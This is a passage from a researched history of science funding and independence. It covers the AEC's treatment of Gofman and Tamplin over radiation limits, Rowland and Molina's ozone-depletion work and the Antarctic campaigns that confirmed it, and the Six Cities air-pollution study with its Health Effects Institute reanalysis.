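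The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence through a committee on the biological effects of ionising radiation, known as BEIR. *Summary and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of its report *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972), estimated that the same dose of 5 rems over 30 years would cause roughly 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. With 200 million people each receiving 0.17 rem a year, the collective dose is 34 million person-rems a year, which allows a direct comparison of the risks.

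| Estimate | Extra cancer deaths a year | Deaths per million person-rems |
|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, lower | 16,000 | 470 |
| Gofman and Tamplin, higher | 32,000 | 940 |
| BEIR, lowest | 3,000 | 90 |
| BEIR, most likely | 6,000 | 180 |
| BEIR, highest | 15,000 | 440 |

The committee thus thought Gofman and Tamplin had probably overstated the danger, by a factor of nearly three on their lower figure and more than five on their higher one. But it accepted much of their argument. Like them, it extrapolated in a straight line from high doses to low ones, and it concluded that on this basis nobody could still assume genetic damage mattered far more than cancer. Gofman told the magazine Mother Earth News that he and Tamplin had estimated a risk per unit of dose 20 times the official estimates of 1969. If he was right, the committee's most likely figure was also several times higher than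 the official ones. Scientists still disagree about whether the straight line holds at very low doses.

The AEC had a stronger case on how much radiation people would receive. Gofman and Tamplin had based their calculation on the 0.17 rem that the rules allowed, but AEC officials said nuclear power would never expose the public to anything near that much. The committee agreed that the average could stay below about 0.001 rem if reactors worked as designed and there was no catastrophic accident. At that dose, the committee's most likely estimate comes to about 35 deaths a year.

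Gofman replied that if the AEC never intended to use the allowance, it should have no trouble giving up nine-tenths of it. He recalled that officials then said they might need the margin. The committee agreed with him on this point, writing that society could meet its needs with far lower exposures and that the existing guide was to that extent "unnecessarily high", though it did not propose a new number.

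### How the AEC and the laboratory responded

After the San Francisco talk, Livermore's new director, Michael May, told Gofman that the AEC was upset because reporters had called before it knew about the talk. May asked for advance copies of future papers, and Gofman agreed. The next paper was Tamplin's, for a symposium on nuclear power. It came back with so much crossed out that, Gofman said, only the prepositions and conjunctions were left. May's deputy, Roger Batzel, not the AEC, had made the cuts. Tamplin could still give the original version, but only as a private citizen who paid for his own travel and typing. Gofman told the symposium's organiser that Livermore was a "scientific whorehouse", and he and May did not speak for about nine months.

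Gofman then testified to Muskie's Senate subcommittee, which had earlier heard Patterson testify on lead. Gofman said that Representative Chet Holifield summoned him and Tamplin to a private meeting the same day. Holifield chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. By Gofman's account, Holifield complained that they were hurting the atomic energy programme and said of earlier critics, "We got them, and we'll get you."

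The Joint Committee later invited Gofman to a formal hearing, for which he and Tamplin wrote about 14 papers. Livermore hesitated to print the 178 pages of testimony. Batzel gave way when Gofman threatened to tell Holifield that the laboratory was refusing to print it. Gofman mailed 100 of the 250 copies to scientists around the country, and the papers eventually appeared in the Congressional Record. The AEC and the laboratory could make publication unpleasant but could not stop it once members of Congress wanted to hear the results.

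They had more control over staff and money. Colleagues who had filled Gofman's office every morning stopped coming. Two scientists told him privately that they agreed with his calculations but would not help. He paraphrased part of their explanation as "If I help you, they'll slice my throat." The two also pointed out that he had a professorship and they did not. By 1972 Tamplin had lost all 13 of his staff. Officials told the press that the 13 were unwanted, which Gofman called a fabrication.

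Gofman's own research, on chromosomes and cancer, cost $250,000 a year. In 1972 Batzel, by then the laboratory's director, told him that the AEC had asked Livermore a year earlier to take the money away. Batzel said the laboratory had refused; it disagreed with Gofman about nuclear power but thought his chromosome work was very good. The AEC was now threatening to cut $250,000 from the laboratory's budget, which would put 13 other people out of work. Gofman decided that nobody should lose a job because of him.

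Gofman asked Frank Rauscher, the head of the National Cancer Institute, to take over the funding. Rauscher seemed optimistic, but weeks later a lower-ranking official wrote that the work was outside the institute's main interests. Gofman assumed that someone had warned Rauscher about him, but he had no evidence. He did not mention submitting a proposal to a review panel, so there are no known reviewers' scores to compare with the decision. He closed the programme the day he told Batzel.

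The AEC denied persecuting anyone. Its inspector general reported that he found no evidence of harassment, and a committee evaluated the chromosome programme, so officials could present the cut as an ordinary scientific decision. When Gofman complained about attacks by AEC staff, Seaborg replied that commissioners did not intervene in the departments and told him to settle the matter with Totter. *The Atomic Energy Commission under Nixon* (Seaborg and Loeb, 1993) has a chapter on the dispute called "Furor Over Radiation Standards". Gofman found mistakes in the book but conceded that Seaborg had credited him and Tamplin with presenting their case well.

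In 1994 Gofman telephoned Seaborg and asked that he, May and Batzel apologize publicly. Seaborg seemed willing until the other two refused. Gofman said that in the argument that followed, Seaborg defended himself by saying he had "opted for lesser sanctions" than other commissioners wanted. If Gofman remembered this correctly, it is the strongest evidence against the inspector general's finding, because it means the commissioners discussed punishing him. Batzel's story of the budget threat is also evidence against the finding, since an agency that thought a project scientifically weak would not need to threaten other people's jobs. But we have both statements only from Gofman, and only the AEC's own records could confirm them.

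Livermore never dismissed Gofman. Batzel told him he was welcome to stay and could take his equipment to Berkeley if he found the money. Without a research programme, Gofman saw little reason to stay, and he returned to his professorship. He became an emeritus professor in December 1973, at 55, which the American Institute of Physics describes as early retirement. His professorship had given him somewhere to go, but it could not replace his laboratory. He later thought it was a mistake not to have brought his case to Berkeley's academic senate or to the regents. Because he never did, nobody found out whether the university would have defended him. Gofman did not mention any similar guarantee for Tamplin.

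### One agency with conflicting duties

The present nuclear regulator commissioned Walker's history *Containing the Atom* (1992) but, he writes, did not restrict it. The book traces the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which also left the agency making weapons. The AEC gave regulation the smallest share of its attention and money, and it sponsored most of the research that might reveal a danger. Few agencies have combined so many conflicting roles, though the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, is also part of a department charged with promoting business.

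The University of California ran Livermore under contract, so Gofman and Tamplin were formally university employees. The contract gave them little protection, because the AEC controlled the laboratory's budget. By threatening to cut that budget, the AEC could make a manager choose between keeping one critic and keeping 13 other employees, even if the manager valued the critic's work.

Congress might have corrected this, but as Walker explains, the Joint Committee was the only committee that oversaw the AEC, and both chambers usually accepted its advice on atomic energy. An AEC scientist would normally have had to take a complaint to the programme's strongest supporters. Gofman and Tamplin got a friendlier hearing from Muskie's subcommittee because it dealt with pollution and did not depend on the AEC or the Joint Committee.

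The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Garwin notes in *Seaborg Relates a Cautionary Tale About Government* that two agencies replaced it in 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons, reactor development and the national laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, but not the AEC's duty to promote the nuclear industry.

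However, most research on the health effects of radiation went to the second agency, and in 1977 to the new Department of Energy, so the government's nuclear developers still paid the people who looked for harm. Gofman named Thomas Mancuso, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, as a later victim of this arrangement. In 1977 Mancuso lost his federal contract to study workers at the Hanford plutonium plant, after he and two British colleagues had linked low doses there to cancer. Other scientists criticised their methods, so the government may also have had scientific reasons for ending the contract. The Department of Energy did not agree until 1990 to hand responsibility for much of its research on nuclear workers to the federal health department.

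Separating promotion from research would not necessarily have protected Wilhelm Hueper, a pathologist who ran the environmental cancer section of the National Cancer Institute from 1948 to 1964. The institute had no nuclear industry to promote. By the 1930s European doctors had largely established that radon, a radioactive gas, caused lung cancer in miners, and in 1952 Hueper planned to warn Colorado doctors that American uranium miners faced the same danger. The AEC, which bought the uranium, objected. By Hueper's account, his superiors told him to remove the passage, and he withdrew the talk instead. The Public Health Service, the institute's parent agency, then barred him from field studies of workers, though he kept his salary and could still experiment on animals. Other Public Health Service scientists continued to follow the miners, and in the early 1960s they reported the excess of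 lung cancer that Hueper had predicted.

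## The ozone layer: federal grants and government expeditions

In 1972 the AEC's threats led Gofman to close his research programme at Livermore. A year later the same agency let F. Sherwood Rowland (1927–2012), a tenured chemistry professor at the University of California, Irvine, use some of its funding to study the refrigerant gases known as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Rowland had no training in atmospheric science. Within months he and Mario Molina, a postdoctoral researcher, calculated that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

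The calculation needed little more than Rowland's existing grant, but scientists needed a British station in Antarctica, a NASA satellite and two research aircraft to confirm it. The companies that made CFCs paid for part of the aircraft campaign.

### A grant renewal with room for a new question

Rowland won his first grant as a young instructor at Princeton, but his department chairman told him that he could not hold it alone and should add the chairman's name, according to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022). He left for the University of Kansas in 1956 and became Irvine's first chemistry chairman in 1964. From 1956 the AEC funded his research on "hot atoms", which nuclear reactions eject with enough energy to cause unusual chemistry. Rowland dealt with the agency himself, whereas Patterson had needed Harrison Brown to win AEC money for him.

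The AEC also led Rowland to the ozone problem, more or less by accident. According to Bonolis's *F. Sherwood Rowland*, after a conference in Salzburg in about 1970 he shared a train compartment with an AEC official who organised workshops for chemists and meteorologists. At one of these workshops, in Florida in January 1972, he heard about measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock. Lovelock had invented a very sensitive detector and found the CFC trichlorofluoromethane in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. The atmosphere seemed to hold about as much of the gas as industry had ever made, which suggested that nothing was removing it.

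Rowland wanted to know what would eventually happen to trichlorofluoromethane in the atmosphere, and he added the question to his yearly Atomic Energy Commission proposal for 1973. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalled that the agency agreed on the condition that he take the money from his radioactivity research.

A new application would probably have been harder to win, because reviewers would have been asked to back a nuclear chemist with almost no record in atmospheric science who wanted to study a gas that most chemists considered harmless. For a renewal, the AEC only had to trust someone it had funded for 17 years, and it risked no extra money. The work was also cheap because a laboratory in London had already measured how fast the important reactions ran, so the project mainly required Molina's time.

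The University of California now uses the discovery to argue for federal research funding, and *UC Irvine research saved life on Earth as we know it* (Busiek, 2025) credits the AEC's funding. The AEC did pay for the work, but it had not asked for research on CFCs. It also had nothing to lose from the findings, since it neither made nor promoted refrigerants.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Molina had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, where he worked with lasers. Rowland offered him several projects and he chose the CFCs. He and Rowland first checked the usual processes that remove gases from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and reactive molecules attack most compounds that contain hydrogen. CFCs are colourless and almost insoluble, and the main ones contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them.

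They therefore drift around the lower atmosphere for decades. Eventually some reach an altitude of 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Rowland and Molina estimated that the average molecule of Lovelock's gas would last 40 to 55 years. The chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom that might otherwise have helped to make new ozone. The two oxygen atoms bond, releasing the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen.

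Rowland and Molina estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something else removed it. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Rowland at first assumed that they had made a huge mistake. When they could not find one, he told his wife that the work was going well but might mean the end of the world.

Two other scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had found the same pair of reactions earlier in 1973. They were studying volcanoes and the exhaust of NASA's planned space shuttle. Neither seemed to put enough chlorine into the upper atmosphere to matter much, but CFCs did.

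*Nature* published Rowland and Molina's paper in June 1974, and hardly anyone noticed. That summer, Rowland and Molina wrote a much longer version, which ran to 150 pages. Rowland (1987) explained that he submitted it to the AEC as an unofficial supplement to his yearly report because he feared a journal's reviewers would delay it. The AEC required only a short progress summary, and he mentioned no attempt by the agency to edit the longer version. He and Molina took five copies to a chemistry conference in September, where a press conference made the theory national news. About 250 more copies went out over the next few weeks.

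In 1975 two groups sent containers up on balloons and found that the amount of CFC fell with altitude almost exactly as Rowland and Molina had predicted. Other groups calculated the effect on ozone, and their results agreed within a factor of about two. According to Physics Today, some groups expected an eventual loss of about 7 percent or more if releases continued at the 1972 rate. The National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976, and in 1978 US regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. But nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. The amount of ozone overhead varies with the seasons, the weather and the solar cycle, which could easily hide a decline of one or two percent.

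### What the dispute cost Rowland

Rowland called for a ban on CFCs almost immediately and repeated the call to reporters, Congress and state legislatures for more than a decade. *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 profile in the Los Angeles Times, describes the response. Manufacturers called the theory "purely speculative". In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was orchestrating criticism of CFCs. Industry officials followed Rowland to his talks, where some asked hostile questions. Organizers of professional meetings invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation.

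After 1978, government and industry rarely asked Rowland to join their panels. A senior EPA official told a newspaper that in the previous couple of years the agency had been pressured to leave Rowland out of meetings, or at least to invite an industry scientist to counter him. The official did not say who had pressured the agency or whether it had given in.

University chemists also avoided Rowland. Cicerone recalled that no chemistry department invited him to lecture between about 1975 and 1985. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, two of whom worked with him at Irvine, add that few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers applied to join him. That probably hurt more than the insults, because students do much of the work in a university laboratory.

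Industry may not have caused all of this. Cicerone thought many chemists felt unqualified to judge such a new subject, or found the link to a human activity too big a step. Kevin Fay, who ran a lobby for CFC makers and users, argued that Rowland's campaigning cast doubt on his scientific judgement. Rowland could also be abrasive, and at one meeting he called a rival explanation for the Antarctic losses "the tooth fairy theory".

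He kept his research funding. In 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal grants, and he had been a member of the National Academy of Sciences for ten years. He was also only partly excluded. He had served on the Academy's first panel on CFCs, a group of five that met in October 1974, and later on the NASA panel that settled whether ozone was declining.

It is hard to say how much tenure helped Rowland, because there is no sign that anyone tried to have him dismissed. It did mean he could be unpopular with other chemistry departments for ten years without needing one of them to hire him. Molina did not have tenure when the paper appeared. He still testified at some of the hearings, but Rowland soon became the main spokesman.

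### The long record at Halley

A professor whose grants last a few years cannot easily promise to repeat the same measurement for three decades. The British Antarctic Survey, a government research body, measured ozone for that long at Halley Bay, a station Britain set up for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Its staff used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight. Ozone absorbs one much more than the other, so their ratio at the ground shows how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists express the result in Dobson units, and the global average is about 300.

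Nobody had planned a thirty-year study. Joe Farman, who oversaw this work for the Survey, told an American Institute of Physics interviewer that they carried on after the Geophysical Year because it seemed short-sighted to stop. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, Farman (1977) reported that the early calculations for different instruments had used inconsistent constants, and he recalculated the whole series. Without that correction, a later reader could have mistaken a change of instrument for a change in ozone.

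In the early 1980s the Survey was looking for savings and nearly ended the ozone measurements at Halley, just as they were becoming important. HuffPost UK quotes Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists responsible for the data, who wrote that "nothing seemed to be changing, and there seemed little reason to keep it going." The October averages had begun to fall in the late 1970s, but the people planning the budget did not know it. The measurements continued because the government gave the Survey more money after the Falklands war of 1982, for strategic reasons unrelated to ozone.

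In May 1985 Farman, Shanklin and Brian Gardiner reported in *Nature* that October ozone over Halley had fallen from between 300 and 320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. They suggested that rising CFC levels in the air were responsible. Models had predicted a loss of several percent over many decades, but the British record showed a loss of more than a third in about one decade.

Long records can be interrupted even after they have proved useful. The Survey later had to leave Halley without staff in winter. The BBC's *UK Antarctic base restores ozone monitoring* reports that the station produced no ozone data for two years before an automated instrument took over.

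### What NASA's satellite had seen

NASA was already measuring ozone over the whole planet. Congress had directed it by law in 1975 to study and monitor the upper atmosphere, and the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required regular reports on the ozone layer. This mandate let NASA build instruments and keep teams together for years without waiting for a professor to propose the work. The agency also had a small stake of its own, because the shuttle's rockets released chlorine at high altitude.

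NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been flying over Antarctica since 1978, yet a British team with a ground instrument published first. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, disputes the popular explanation that NASA's computers threw the low readings away. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because nobody expected real values that low, but it did not delete them. The satellite's lowest October readings fell from about 250 units in 1979 to 175 in 1983, so they crossed the threshold only a year or two before the British paper.

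NASA's scientists noticed the flags in 1984. They hesitated partly because a ground instrument at the South Pole seemed to show normal ozone, but its figures later turned out to be wrong. After the British paper appeared, the satellite data quickly showed that the loss covered the whole south polar region, which a single station could not have established. The Halley team had a longer record than the satellite and so a firmer idea of what was normal.

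### The 1986 expedition

Susan Solomon, a chemist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and oceans, read the British paper early because *Nature* had asked her to review it. In August 1986 she led a team to McMurdo, the main US station in Antarctica. The team had 18 scientists from four institutions, according to Solomon's *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986*. The NSF, which operates McMurdo, funded the teams from NOAA and the University of Wyoming, according to a NOAA history. Zurer's *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1987) lists NASA, NOAA and the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the American industry's trade body, as cosponsors with the NSF.

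Scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation, and each predicted something that the expedition could look for.

| Explanation | Prediction | Findings at McMurdo in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| High solar activity made nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone | Plenty of nitrogen oxides, with most of the loss near the top of the ozone layer | Less nitrogen dioxide than the team had seen anywhere else, with most of the loss at about 12 to 20 kilometres |
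| Changing air circulation brought ozone-poor air up from below | Rising air | Fine particles sinking, though critics doubted that they tracked the air |
| Chlorine, mostly from CFCs, destroyed ozone | Far more chlorine monoxide than usual at the same altitudes | About 50 to 100 times as much as standard models expected |

The results ruled out the solar theory, but supporters of the other two theories kept arguing. In October, the team told a Washington briefing by satellite link that it had "strong evidence" of a chemical cause (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The following June, supporters of the rival theories were shouting at each other at a NASA meeting.

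The critics had some good points. The group from the State University of New York at Stony Brook that measured chlorine monoxide had also reported surprisingly little nitrous oxide and then had to revise its figures. If the group had misread one gas, it might have misread the other. However, Solomon's team had measured a related compound, chlorine dioxide, with a different instrument and found about 50 times the expected amount. Two unusual results from separate methods were harder to explain as one group's mistake.

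The chlorine theory also needed a new mechanism, because the part of the Antarctic atmosphere where ozone was disappearing has too few free oxygen atoms for the second of Rowland and Molina's reactions to run quickly. In 1986, Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that clouds caused the loss. Most chlorine in the atmosphere is held in compounds that do not attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, these compounds react on the surfaces of cloud particles and release chlorine in forms that spring sunlight can break apart. The chlorine then forms chlorine monoxide, whose molecules react with each other and free the chlorine again without oxygen atoms. The 1974 theory had correctly identified chlorine as the cause of ozone loss, but it had not predicted where the worst damage would occur or how fast.

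### The 1987 aircraft campaign

The instruments at McMurdo could only observe the air from the ground at one site. In August 1987 NASA sent two aircraft to Punta Arenas in southern Chile to fly into the affected air. The ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, carried a single pilot and 14 experiments to about 20 kilometres. A converted DC-8 airliner flew lower but much further, carrying seven experiments and the scientists who ran them.

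The flying was dangerous. On its first trip the ER-2 turned back early because the air had reached −90°C, cold enough for its fuel to start freezing. A pilot who came down in the sea could expect to survive only a few minutes.

Zurer put the cost at about $10 million, excluding instrument development. Tuck, the campaign's project scientist, gave a total of about $15 million in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017). The two figures may cover different things. By either figure, six weeks of flying cost at least 12 times the value of all the federal grants Rowland was managing in 1988. No university could have paid for the campaign, and none had the planes.

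The most useful instrument, which the Harvard chemist James Anderson had built for balloons, measured chlorine monoxide directly as the ER-2 flew through it. On 23 August, only a few days after the sun returned, chlorine monoxide inside the polar air mass was about a hundred times its normal level, while ozone was almost the same inside and out. On 16 September, chlorine monoxide was still very high, but about two-thirds of the ozone was gone. Along the edge of the air mass, ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose, and vice versa.

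The September flight alone would have been less convincing, because two gases can vary in opposite directions when a plane crosses between two kinds of air, even if neither gas affects the other. The August flight largely deals with this objection, because the chlorine monoxide was there before the ozone disappeared. Losing two-thirds of the ozone in 24 days works out at about 4.5 percent a day, which is consistent with Tuck's recollection that chlorine was destroying ozone at "a few percent per day".

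Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, on 16 September, the same day as the decisive flight, so the best evidence came too late to influence the original text. Tuck wrote that the results immediately affected the negotiations, but this can be only partly true. Early results may have reached the negotiators, who certainly knew about the 1986 expedition. The evidence from the decisive flight mattered more for the later amendments, which replaced a 50 percent cut in production with a complete phase-out.

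### Why joint funding did not discredit the results

CFC makers began paying for atmospheric research before Rowland took up the subject. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (1985) dates its programme to a meeting of 15 companies in 1972. A panel on which each supporting company had one vote directed the research. By February 1986 the panel had 19 supporters, had reviewed about 580 proposals and funded about $18 million of work, according to the association's *Recent Research Results and Future Directions* (1986).

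The companies had an obvious interest in the answer, and research could help them delay action. When Rowland and Molina's theory became public, manufacturers announced their own study and suggested that natural causes such as volcanoes were more likely to explain any loss. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Summary of Recent Research Results* (1981) reported that two statistical groups funded by the association had found a slight rise in ozone during the 1970s, too small to be significant. Although the industry funding is a reasonable ground for suspicion, other analysts were finding much the same. As late as 1985, the combined records from northern ground stations seemed to show no significant loss.

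The expeditions were safer from the companies' influence, partly because the association was a minor partner. Tuck lists it last of seven kinds of funder and does not say how much it gave. The association expected to commit about $1.8 million to all its CFC research in 1986, which would have covered only 12 to 18 percent of the cost of the 1987 flights. NASA managed the campaign and owned the aircraft, so the companies could have embarrassed the organisers by pulling out but probably could not have stopped the flights.

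The mission's design also made its findings more credible. The joint announcement, *Interagency cooperative scientific program to investigate antarctic ozone hole*, promised experiments that would test the existing theories and collect broader data in case none of them worked. Some of the scientists were also undecided. Tuck, the mission's leader, told Zurer that August that he expected both chemistry and air movements to play a part, and his uncertainty made a result in favour of chlorine more persuasive.

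The sponsors did not control the conclusions. Before leaving Chile, the scientists wrote a statement that gave their own views and not necessarily those of the sponsoring organisations (Gaines and Hipskind, 1989, *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)*). On 30 September NASA, NOAA, the NSF and the manufacturers' association issued a joint fact sheet on the initial findings. Because the association had co-issued the fact sheet, it could not easily dismiss the findings as the work of its opponents.

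These protections were fairly informal and came from the way this particular campaign was set up. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and carmakers fund jointly, has a standing structure to keep sponsors from influencing its conclusions, but the ozone campaign had none. If the companies had provided half the money or had a say over the aircraft, they might have had much more influence.

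### NASA's 1988 report and Du Pont's promise

After the Antarctic results, manufacturers could still argue that nobody had shown a decline in ozone over populated countries. Few people live near the South Pole, and the clouds that drive the ozone losses there rarely form elsewhere.

Rowland had been working on this with Neil Harris, using records that other people had kept. The longest came from Arosa, a Swiss mountain town where observers had measured ozone since 1931. Earlier analysts had treated such a record as a single series, but Rowland and Harris divided it into twelve, one for each month, because ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in late summer. They found that several autumn and winter months had significantly less ozone after 1970 than before. Stations in Maine and North Dakota also showed winter losses. Rowland and Harris could do this part of the work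 without aircraft because they had decades of public measurements and the freedom to analyze them in a new way.

NASA and the World Meteorological Organization had meanwhile set up an Ozone Trends Panel under Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had also helped lead the 1987 campaign. Rowland chaired its chapter on total ozone. The panel checked every northern station in the relevant latitudes with at least 22 years of data, and all 18 had less winter ozone in 1976–86 than in the previous 11 years. Comparing two 11-year periods largely cancelled out the solar cycle. On 15 March 1988, NASA reported that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3 percent since 1969, and by as much as 6.2 percent in winter.

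Nine days later the American television programme MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour planned to discuss ozone with two scientists, Rowland and an environmental scientist, and someone from Du Pont, the world's largest CFC maker. Du Pont's public affairs manager complained that the line-up was unbalanced and suggested replacing one of the scientists with Watson, whom the manager called a "true, objective scientist". The reporter dropped Rowland. But Watson, a government scientist, had just chaired the panel that confirmed the losses, and its findings supported Rowland's.

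Du Pont responded to the NASA report by promising for the first time to phase out production of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times. Governments had already begun to restrict the market, since the Montreal treaty, signed six months earlier, aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. But Du Pont had not promised a phase-out when the treaty was signed.

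## Air pollution: the Six Cities study and the Health Effects Institute

Rowland and Harris could analyse old ozone records in a new way because the records were open to anyone. Researchers who study soot often cannot make their data public, because it includes the medical histories of people to whom they promised privacy. In the 1970s a Harvard team began following thousands of adults in six American cities. In 1993 it reported that the death rate was about 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this finding to justify new air standards, critics in industry and Congress demanded the raw data. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which the EPA and vehicle makers fund jointly, arranged for outsiders to check the data in confidence.

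### Two decades of follow-up

The study grew out of the 1973 oil embargo, when power companies seemed likely to replace expensive oil with cheap high-sulphur coal. Researchers at Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health set out to learn how the dirtier smoke would affect people, according to the school's *A giant step towards cleaner air*. The physicians Benjamin Ferris and Frank Speizer led the work. Countway Library's *Center Receives Harvard Six Cities Study Research Data* lists the cities as Steubenville, Ohio; Portage, Wisconsin; Harriman, Tennessee; Watertown, Massachusetts; St. Louis; and Topeka.

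Earlier researchers had compared death rates in clean and dirty cities, but they generally had no direct information on who smoked. If people in dirty cities also smoked more, tobacco could explain the extra deaths. The Harvard team therefore recorded each person's smoking, weight, education and exposure to dust or fumes at work, measured the air in each city, and tracked who died. For each death, the team used a statistical method to compare the person who had died with similar people who were still alive. Over many deaths, these comparisons help to separate the effect of living in a polluted city from the effect of smoking.

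Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine as *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993). After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.47. Smoking had a stronger association with death than pollution did. Pollution was associated with deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not with deaths from all other causes combined. Other causes of death should probably have risen too if residents of dirty cities had simply been poorer or less healthy. Among the pollutants, fine particles had the strongest link with death. These are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel.

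The study needed long-term funding because deaths accumulate slowly in a group of 8,000 adults. A single five-year grant would have ended long before the result was clear. Two of the sponsors were public agencies, the EPA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), which is part of the National Institutes of Health. The Harvard centre behind the study held the longest continually awarded grant in NIEHS history, according to *Environmental Interactions at Harvard*.

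The third sponsor was the Electric Power Research Institute, which supports research relevant to electric utilities. The utilities had an obvious stake in a study of coal smoke. Buderi's *Industry-Supported Labs Battle To Gain Respect* describes how the institute stood by another study it had financed, which found that sulphur dioxide from power plants could aggravate asthma. Industry money evidently did not prevent unwelcome findings in that case. Still, the institute could have withdrawn at any renewal, and public agencies had a more lasting reason to fund the research.

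The American Cancer Society (ACS), a charity, helped to produce the second major study. It had enrolled more than half a million adults in 1982, and Arden Pope and colleagues linked the participants' records to existing air measurements. They reported in 1995 that death rates were 17 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Using existing records was much quicker than recruiting new participants, but the study depended on pollution monitors that governments had paid for.

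### The demand for the raw data

In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these two studies when it set the first national limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists asked for the original data. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a party to the dispute, describes an "aggressive backlash from industry", whose representatives called the research "secret science" because it relied on confidential health records.

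The critics had a reasonable case. Taxpayers had paid for much of the research, and the limits would be costly for companies that burned fuel or made engines. Readers of the published papers could not tell whether someone had miscoded the deaths or picked a convenient statistical model. Some critics also argued that the researchers might not have fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure.

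But the participants had described their health and habits on a promise of confidentiality, and deleting their names would not have been enough to keep it. In a town as small as Portage, someone with the data could probably use a participant's age, sex and date of death to find the name in a local newspaper. The researchers had also accepted restrictions on the data they got from the National Death Index, the federal register they used to trace deaths. Some defenders of the studies added that the data were the investigators' intellectual property, which is a much weaker reason to withhold publicly funded evidence for a regulation.

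In January 1997 the EPA wrote to Dockery and Pope, encouraging them to find a way for other scientists to examine the work. Harvard asked HEI in April to organise an independent reanalysis, and the ACS later did the same.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

The EPA and the American car industry established the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) explains that the institute typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 makers of vehicles and engines. Equal funding means that neither side can easily claim the other bought the result.

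An independent board of directors governs the institute. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Harvard law professor who had been the Watergate special prosecutor. Its current chairman, Richard Meserve, once led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. None of the current directors is listed as working for the EPA or a vehicle maker.

The sponsors have some influence at the start, because HEI consults them on its five-year research plan. After that, scientists take over. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award records, describes the steps. HEI's research committee invites proposals, outside experts evaluate them, and the committee picks the winners. The board checks the selection process before giving final approval. When a study is finished, a separate review committee assesses it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the commentary with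 a report on every study it funds, so sponsors cannot suppress results they dislike.

The chemical manufacturers' panel that funded ozone research gave each company a vote. HEI's sponsors have no vote on who gets the money or what the researchers conclude, although they can steer the institute away from a question by leaving it out of the plan. HEI publishes findings that favour regulating its sponsors. One 2025 study, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes.

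### What the reanalysis did

HEI appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the reanalysis and excluded anyone who had been affiliated with the original studies. The panel included Suresh Moolgavkar, who had published criticism of the Six Cities findings. Another published critic, Frederick Lipfert, sat on an advisory board with people from Mobil, the car workers' union and the EPA. Thirteen teams applied to do the work, and the panel chose one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

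The separation was not perfect. By the time HEI published the results, Speizer, one of the original Six Cities investigators, was on its research committee. He was not on the review committee, which organised the scientific review of Krewski's work.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access. Krewski's team could use all the original data, but only in a secure computing facility, and it could not share the data without the original investigators' written consent. At the end it had to return or dispose of its copies. The original investigators answered questions and could publish comments, but they took no part in the analysis.

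Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the published calculations. It found a few coding errors, which did not materially change the results.

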